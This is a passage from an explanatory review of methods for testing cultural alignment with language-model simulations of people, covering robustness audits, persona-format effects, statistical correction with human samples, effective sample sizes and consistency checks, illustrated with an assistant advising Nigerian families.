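Part of such an effect could come from the software. In the May study, the program recorded a defection whenever it couldn't read an agent's reply after one retry, so a format that led to more unreadable replies would also appear to reduce cooperation. This is a verification problem, and researchers can check for it because the program also logged which replies were invalid.

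Most of the models were more sensitive to formatting when they played against copies of themselves than against fixed strategies. Changing the paragraph to a bullet list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, and by 75.2 points in self-play. Self-play also increased the effect by 46.2 points for Claude and 28.7 points for Gemini, but reduced it by 8.8 points for DeepSeek, whose apparent stability therefore depended partly on its opponent.

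A simple formula illustrates how this can happen. Let *c* be an agent's cooperation rate and *p* its partner's, and suppose that

*c* = *a* + *bp*

where *a* depends on the persona's format and *b* is how strongly the agent responds to its partner. Against a partner whose behaviour is fixed, a change in *a* changes *c* by the same amount. Against a copy of itself, *p* equals *c*, so *c* = *a*/(1 − *b*), and the same change has 1/(1 − *b*) times the effect. With *b* = 0.64, an effect of 27.1 points becomes about 75. If *b* is negative, because agents exploit partners who cooperate, interaction shrinks the effect. The real game is more complicated, since one of the fixed strategies, Tit-for-Tat, copies the agent's previous move.

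The follow-up also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on regulating AI. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points to prose, the agents chose the same type of action, such as a reply or a repost, 99.7% of the time, but the same target only 55.1% of the time. They addressed agents from other camps more often, and the network became less divided by opinion. Comparing only the types of action would have missed nearly all of this change.

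### Matching the audit to the claim

Ye and colleagues propose that every simulation should have a robustness audit, which tests whether its conclusion survives reasonable changes. They group changes to the design into three levels:

- Agent level: the language model, the personas, how agents reason and what they remember.
- Interaction level: who meets whom, what they can do, and how any intervention works.
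- System level: the network, the institutions, and the size and make-up of the population.

A separate group covers changes to presentation but not design, such as persona format, instruction order or label wording.

Stronger claims need stricter audits. A study that only generates hypotheses needs evidence that its result doesn't depend on one prompt, model or random seed. A claim about why something happens needs checks of the personas, memory, interaction rules, environment and measurements. Claims that guide policy or an intervention need the strictest audit, because readers may take them as forecasts. Ye and colleagues also want more checks when agents interact without fixed rules or payoffs, and when mistakes could do more harm. By these criteria, a simulation used to decide whether an assistant is ready for Nigerian families needs an audit near the strictest level.

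Before looking at any results, researchers should write down the claim, the changes they will test and what would count as preserving the claim. They then report the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. When a change breaks the claim, the choice between "limited in scope" and "sensitive to implementation" depends on whether that change should matter. If a simulated family decides differently when the grandparents take part, this may be a fact about families, and the researcher should limit the claim to families with or without participating grandparents. If it decides differently because the personas are written as a table, the result is an artefact and the claim is sensitive to implementation.

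The distinction between relevant and irrelevant details isn't always clear. Ye and colleagues class the number of posts an agent sees as irrelevant to their claim about echo chambers, although it might well affect how divided users become on a real platform. The language of the prompt is similarly ambiguous in a cultural test. Bilingual people may answer differently in each language, but in Kwok and colleagues' study, prompting personas in their native languages made the results worse. A developer who decided whether language was relevant after seeing the results could present an artefact as a discovery about culture.

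An audit's results can also be unstable. In May, Ye and colleagues found that showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five significantly increased division on the network, while making the agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, the activity rate had a significant effect on GPT-5.2 and the number of posts did not. Only the October study corrected for multiple tests, but that correction doesn't explain why the effect of the extra posts was smaller. On a measure that is 0 when agents mix at random and 1 when they interact only with their own camp, the extra posts made a difference of 0.030 in May and 0.001 in October. A single audit that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a setting can be ignored.

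A complete audit is also impractical. The scheme has 13 dimensions, eight for design and five for presentation. Testing two options for each dimension in every combination would take 2¹³, or 8,192, versions of the simulation. Changing one dimension at a time takes only 14 versions, including the original. At 30 runs each, that is 420 runs, which would cost $2,100 to $42,000 at Larooij and Törnberg's prices per run. This cheaper audit would miss effects that appear only when choices are combined.

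### Whether such simulations can contribute anything

Larooij and Törnberg raise the hardest objection. They argue that classical agent-based models were useful for one of two reasons. Simple models, such as Schelling's, explained how a pattern could arise through steps anyone could follow. Detailed models stayed close to data about a real population. Language agents are too complex to provide that kind of explanation and have not been shown to resemble people closely enough to stand in for a real population, so they seem to contribute neither theory nor findings.

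Larooij and Törnberg don't think this has to be permanent. Researchers might show that a simulation gives valid results in one limited setting, or find ways to interpret what the agents are doing. Failing that, simulations could still help with early theorising.

Wu and colleagues would accept claims about a group's general direction, within the boundaries they set for proportions and individuals. Ye and colleagues also reject a general ban on drawing conclusions from simulations, noting that researchers already use them to evaluate policies. They argue that a claim that holds up in an audit with several models deserves more weight than one that doesn't, but less than evidence from people.

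For cultural alignment, the lack of explanation matters less than Larooij and Törnberg's argument suggests. A developer who only wants to know which of two assistants Nigerians will prefer can use a simulator that nobody understands, if it has predicted such preferences correctly before. Explanation becomes important when the developer moves to a new topic or country, where there are no past predictions to rely on. The three invented mechanisms show that a simulation can describe the current situation correctly and still mispredict what happens when that situation changes.

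Robustness can't replace comparison with human behaviour, because a model can produce the same stereotype in every format. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is a separate step.

### Checks for a cultural-alignment test

The table applies these standards to a test of an assistant that gives Nigerian families advice.

| Standard | Check |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Write down the conclusion and the largest tolerable error in advance, such as "approval among Nigerians under 35, within 5 points". |
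| Verification | Read a sample of the prompts and replies, and check how the software counts refusals and unreadable answers. |
| Extreme conditions | Include advice that almost nobody would accept, such as leaving without telling the parents. If the simulated users approve of it, they are too agreeable. |
| Repeated runs | Run the whole test many times and report how much the verdict varies. |
| Sensitivity | Change the format and order of the personas, which shouldn't affect the verdict. Then change something that affects real families, such as whether elders take part, and check that the simulated families react in the same way. |
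| Docking | Repeat the test with a simulator from another company, and decide beforehand whether the scores or only the ranking of assistants must agree. |
| Several patterns | Compare the average verdict, the split of opinion, the reasons people give and the effect of discussion with data from real Nigerians. |
| Unseen data | Fix the prompts, predict the verdicts on new advice, and only then ask real people. |

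The extreme-conditions check, from Sargent's list of techniques, is an easy way to detect politeness in simulated users. A developer can do this check, verification, repeated runs, docking and the first half of the sensitivity check without recruiting anyone, and can abandon a simulation that fails.

The comparison with unseen data is the most expensive. Suppose the simulated approval rate is exactly right, about half of real people approve, and the developer requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the real rate to lie within 5 points of the simulated rate. An 80% chance of passing then requires about 1,050 Nigerian participants, nearly as many as a national round of the World Values Survey. Their answers would already tell the developer what Nigerians think of that advice, so validating the simulation this way is worthwhile only if the developer will use it for advice the participants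 haven't judged. However, Sargent warns that accuracy under the conditions tested doesn't guarantee accuracy under others.

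## Correcting simulations with human data

A developer who has recruited 100 Nigerians to test a simulation can also use their answers to estimate the simulation's error and then remove it. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration, or correction, and contrast it with two looser ways of using simulated people.

### What each use of a simulation can support

Hullman and colleagues accept "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers use a partial check to justify trusting the simulation elsewhere. However, they accept it only for exploratory work, not for confirming a claim about people, because even small errors can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose real Nigerians rate assistant A's advice 6.5 and assistant B's 6.8, while simulated Nigerians rate A 6.8 and B 6.5. Each rating is off by only 0.3 points and the errors cancel on average, but the simulated ratings put the wrong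 assistant ahead.

A model's errors can greatly distort an analysis even when the model is usually right. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but a regression that used them in place of human labels was off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Researchers could rule this out without a correction only if they knew that the model hadn't seen the test material in training and that its errors were unrelated to what they wanted to compare. Few developers of the largest models publish their training data, and checking the errors requires the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

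A check against human data also applies only to the set-up that researchers tested. Cummins (2025) compared 252 ways of building a silicon sample and found that they differed substantially in how well they reproduced the ranking of participants, the distribution of answers and the correlations between scales.

Researchers can check a simulator against human answers on only some questions and generalise to the rest, provided they choose those questions at random from a fixed list. If a developer writes 500 family dilemmas and puts a random 50 to real people, the simulator's accuracy on those 50 is a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 500, even if the model has memorised some of them. It is not a reliable estimate of accuracy on dilemmas outside the list.

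Hullman and colleagues see less risk in "simulate-then-validate", where a simulation only helps researchers choose what to study. A developer might simulate reactions to 20 versions of some advice and test the three best-rated on real Nigerians. Every claim about Nigerians then rests on real answers, but the developer may already have dropped the version they would have liked most. In one set of simulated experiments the paper cites, the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Reactions to two sensible pieces of advice probably differ only slightly too, so a simulation could rank them in the wrong order.

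Correcting simulations with human data is the only one of these approaches that can give a valid confidence interval for an estimate about people, and only under certain assumptions.

### How the correction works

Suppose a developer wants to know how well some advice fits Nigerians' values, on a scale from 1 to 10.

1. The simulator answers as each of 2,000 Nigerians, using profiles with details such as age, region and religion. The average rating is 6.4.
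2. The developer asks a random sample of 100 other Nigerians the same question. Their average is 5.0.
3. The simulator answers as each of those 100 people, using the same kind of profile. The average is 6.6.
4. The average difference, human minus simulated, is 5.0 − 6.6, or −1.6.
5. The corrected estimate is 6.4 − 1.6, or 4.8.

A constant error in the simulator's ratings cancels out. If the simulator rated everything one point higher, the simulated mean would be 7.4 and the average difference would be −2.6, which still add up to 4.8.

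The result is lower than the 100 people's own average because the simulator gave those people slightly higher ratings than it gave the 2,000. This is a hint that the sample happened to include too many people who like such advice. How much weight the hint deserves depends on how well simulated ratings track real ones. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, therefore use a version with an adjustable weight, λ:

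corrected mean = *h* + λ(*S* − *s*)

Here *h* is the average human answer, *s* is the simulator's average for the same people, and *S* is its average for the large group. A weight of 1 gives 4.8, as above. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation and gives 5.0. The most precise estimate comes from

λ = ρσₕ / (σₛ(1 + *n*/*N*))

where ρ is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers, σₕ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers, *n* is the number of real people and *N* is the number of additional simulated ones. With a correlation of 0.3 and equal standard deviations, the weight is 0.29 and the estimate is 4.94.

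The same method can correct how opinion is split among the answers to a question. For each answer, the developer counts everyone who chose it as 1 and everyone else as 0, then corrects that answer's share.

### How many people the simulated answers are worth

With the best weight, the corrected mean is as precise as the average of a larger human sample would be. The size of that sample is

effective sample size = *n* / (1 − ρ²*N*/(*N* + *n*))

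The table applies this to 100 people and 2,000 simulated answers. Its last column shows the result if the developer always uses a weight of 1 and the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones.

| Correlation | Effective sample size, best weight | Effective sample size, weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 49 |
| 0.3 | 109 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 131 | 95 |
| 0.7 | 188 | 154 |
| 0.9 | 438 | 400 |

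At a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 simulated answers add as much precision as surveying about nine more people. Millions of simulated answers would only make the estimate as precise as surveying 110 people in total. With a weight of 1, the simulation makes the estimate less precise than the 100 people's answers alone.

Real correlations tend to be at the lower end, as in *Answering the persona, not the person*, where they stayed below 0.3.

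Simulated answers add precision only if they correlate with human answers within the population whose average the developer wants. A simulator may correctly predict that Nigerians are more religious than Swedes without predicting which Nigerians are more religious than others. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports this kind of pattern for two open-weight models, based on 42 survey items in 30 European Social Survey countries. If personas specify only a nationality, the simulated answers within a country differ only by chance, so their correlation with human answers is zero and they add no precision.

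This puts groups that simulators represent poorly at a disadvantage. Suppose a developer wants the precision that 200 interviews would give in each of two groups, and has 2,000 simulated answers for each. If simulated and human answers correlate at 0.7 in one group and 0.2 in the other, the developer needs to interview about 107 people from the first and 193 from the second. The correction removes the bias in both groups, but it saves only about 7 interviews in the second, the kind of group where simulation was supposed to help most.

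If each participant rates the advice of two assistants, the relevant correlation is between the real and simulated differences in rating. Chen and colleagues point out that this can be much higher or lower than the correlation between the real and simulated ratings. For example, a simulator might correctly predict who gives generous ratings but not which assistant each person prefers.

The table's figures are also slightly optimistic because they assume the developer knows the best weight. The developer has to estimate it from the human sample, which adds noise. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows, for normally distributed answers, that the tuned correction always does worse than human data alone when the correlation is zero. When the correlation isn't zero, the correction helps only above a minimum sample size.

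### Whether the saving is worth the trouble

Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate the bias would be just as happy using that data alone. That depends on the prices of human and simulated answers. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) uses an example in which a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent. At those prices, the 2,100 simulated answers in the Nigerian example cost $21. At a correlation of 0.3, they replace nine people, who would cost $45, so the developer saves $24. At 0.7, they replace 88 people, who would cost $440, so the developer saves $419.

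Even with a good simulator, most of the money should go to people. van Loon and Kanopka's software divides a $5,000 budget for a hypothetical experiment in which the correlations are about 0.64 and 0.77, well above what simulated survey respondents usually achieve. It recommends spending $4,850 on 970 people and $150 on simulated answers for 7,500 more. This combination is expected to be as precise as a sample of about 1,900 people.

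### What the correction assumes

The human participants must be a random sample of the population that the simulated profiles describe. An online panel of English-speaking graduates in Lagos would correct the simulation towards that group's views. If researchers know how the sample differs from the population, they can reweight it, but reweighting adds assumptions about who took part and why.

The people and the simulator must also answer the same question. The error of −1.6 applies to one piece of advice, so it can't correct the ratings of another. Borrowing a correction from other countries, as Zerhoudi did, can reduce errors considerably, but it assumes that the simulator makes similar mistakes in every country, so it loses the statistical guarantee.

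The simulator must not have trained on the human answers that researchers use for the correction. Otherwise, its errors on the people who gave those answers would be unusually small, and the correction would be too small for everyone else.

More simulated answers can't make up for a failed assumption. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* makes this point about a related method that calibrates simulated answers on earlier experiments with users. If how simulated responses relate to human ones changes from one sample to the next, even an infinite number of simulated answers would reveal only the tested change's effect on the language model, not on users.

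Even when every assumption holds, the correction is right on average but not in every sample. If a developer happens to recruit 100 unusually traditional Nigerians, the estimate will be too traditional.

### Results with real data

The gains in published work are modest. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 that a language model predicted. According to Hullman and colleagues, this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35.

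*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested correction on American surveys with four small models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The goal was to estimate the average answer to a question about food intake, living standards or the Supreme Court. Without correction, four ways of simulating respondents were off by 35% to 86% on average. Correction using 100 people's answers and a tuned weight reduced the average error to between 2.8% and 5.4%.

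Most of that improvement came from the 100 human answers. The tuned weights averaged 0.15 for food intake, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of those answers. The main comparison omits that average, so it doesn't show how much error would remain without any simulation. The simulated answers increased the effective sample size by 14% in the best case and by 1% to 7% on average. With a weight of 1, they reduced it by 32% to 43%, roughly in line with the table's values for low correlations.

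When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between training the simulator and correcting it, the error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction. Training on more answers tended to improve precision, but the error grew and the results became less certain. Developers can't use the same answers for both purposes without losing the guarantee. Training on survey answers can also make the simulated population less varied, as it did in Ziaei's study.

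Correcting simulated results for a whole population can make them less accurate for one of its groups. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted everyone's simulated food intake to match the corrected overall average, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. Correcting a simulated Malaysia with one national sample could likewise make the results for Malaysian Chinese less accurate. To avoid this, the developer needs a random sample from each group and a separate correction for each.

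### Personas built from measured values

Human data can also improve the simulated people themselves. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (May 2026), Abels and colleagues built personas by turning each real respondent's answers to the WVS items behind the cultural map into short descriptions of that person's values. They then had a model answer other WVS questions as someone with those values. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, on 10 populations, from Ghana and Jordan to Sweden and the United Kingdom.

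For most combinations of model and country, these personas predicted the national average more accurately than prompts with a nationality or demographic details. The gains were largest for countries that models otherwise simulate poorly, such as Ghana. Adding the nationality to the value descriptions made only a modest difference, so the descriptions already contained much of what the models could infer from the country's name.

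The simulated answers still varied too little. Raising the sampling temperature spreads them out, but it usually also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues prevent this with a second adjustment:

*qₖ* ∝ *pₖ*^(1/*T*) × exp(β*rₖ*)

Here *pₖ* is the model's original probability for answer *k*, *rₖ* is that answer's value on the scale, and *qₖ* is the new probability. A temperature *T* above 1 flattens the distribution, and β tilts it to restore the original average. The invented example below uses *T* = 3.

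| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 80% | 8% | 1% | 1% | 2.03 | 0.56 |
| Higher temperature only | 21% | 41% | 19% | 10% | 10% | 2.46 | 1.19 |
| Higher temperature, average held fixed | 32% | 45% | 14% | 5% | 4% | 2.03 | 0.99 |

The researchers chose the temperature for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the adjusted distributions matched the human ones much better. But the adjustment preserves any error in the average, so a human sample is still needed to correct that error. The adjustment also doesn't determine which opinions the same person tends to hold. Kumagae and Kaneko found that simulated respondents still covered the real population poorly after the split of answers to every question was correct.

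A developer can use this method only where a survey has already measured people's values. The method has no statistical guarantee. It would improve a corrected estimate mainly by raising the correlation with individual answers, which Abels and colleagues don't claim to have achieved.

### When more persona details help

Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested which details are worth adding to a persona. Six Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered 20 questions from each of four American and German surveys: the ten on which people disagreed most and the ten on which they agreed most.

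When given personas with five details, the models matched the real split better on the divisive questions than on the others. Without personas, they did better on the questions where people mostly agreed. This makes sense if a model's default is the majority answer. A persona can then help account for disagreement, but where nearly everyone agrees, it mainly makes the model more likely to depart from the right answer.

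Choosing the five survey answers that correlated most strongly with the target question as the details worked best. Asking the language model to choose the details worked less well, and smaller models often chose different ones when asked again. However, calculating the correlations requires people's answers to the target question, which a developer with a new question doesn't have. A small pilot survey could supply those answers, but the developer would then need other participants for the correction.

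### Checks that need few human answers

Before paying for a human sample, a developer can look for signs that a simulation is broken. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two such checks and try them on nine models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. The models used a six-point scale to rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups.

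The check for logical consistency compares a simulated average person with simulated men and women. If men rate a claim 2 and women rate it 4, the average person's rating must fall between 2 and 4. In a stricter version, the same mix of men and women must explain the average person's ratings for every claim on a topic. Of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, only 12 could plausibly have met the basic requirement for at least 80% of claims, and 19 passed the stricter version. Some failures may be less serious, because when simulated men and women answer almost alike, the average person's rating can easily fall outside the narrow gap between them by chance.

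The other check compares the simulation with what informed people expect. Men and women should agree about the claim that a circle is round and differ on claims about abortion. No model met both expectations.

Developers could easily adapt these checks to cultures. A simulated average Malaysian's ratings should fall between those of the simulated ethnic groups, and simulated Malays and Chinese should agree that a circle is round. But a simulation that rates everything two points too high for every group would pass both checks.

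A caricature can also pass the test of expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 passed the abortion check with a gap of 3.42 points between men and women, even though it exaggerated the gap by 1.65 points compared with a small human survey. Llama 3 passed with a gap of only 0.13 points, while Mistral Large failed with 0.53, because the check required the gap to be statistically significant but not realistic in size. If the developer's expectations about a culture are stereotypes, a simulation that reproduces those stereotypes will pass.

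### Why a corrected survey doesn't correct an interacting society

The statistical correction changes an estimate but not the simulated answers. Krsteski and colleagues warn that this matters when researchers ask follow-up questions. It matters even more when agents talk to each other, because each biased answer influences the next agent.

Suppose 45% of a real community and 55% of a simulated one approve of some advice, and in both, the minority adopts the majority's view during discussion. Approval ends at 0% in the real community and 100% in the simulated one. A survey before the discussion would correctly show that the simulation's approval rate is 10 points too high, but subtracting 10 points from the simulation's final result would give 90% instead of 0%.

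Starting the agents with the right opinions would fix this example, but it wouldn't fix a simulator whose agents converge too readily, as in Chuang and colleagues' study, or don't express their assigned values, as in Atif and colleagues' study.

A developer can instead correct the outcome of the interaction, by having real groups discuss the same advice and comparing them with simulated groups built from the same people's profiles. The formulas must then treat each group as one observation, because they assume independent observations and people who have talked to each other aren't independent. A hundred people in groups of four therefore count as 25 observations. If real and simulated outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, adding 2,000 simulated groups would give about the same precision as 27 real groups alone.
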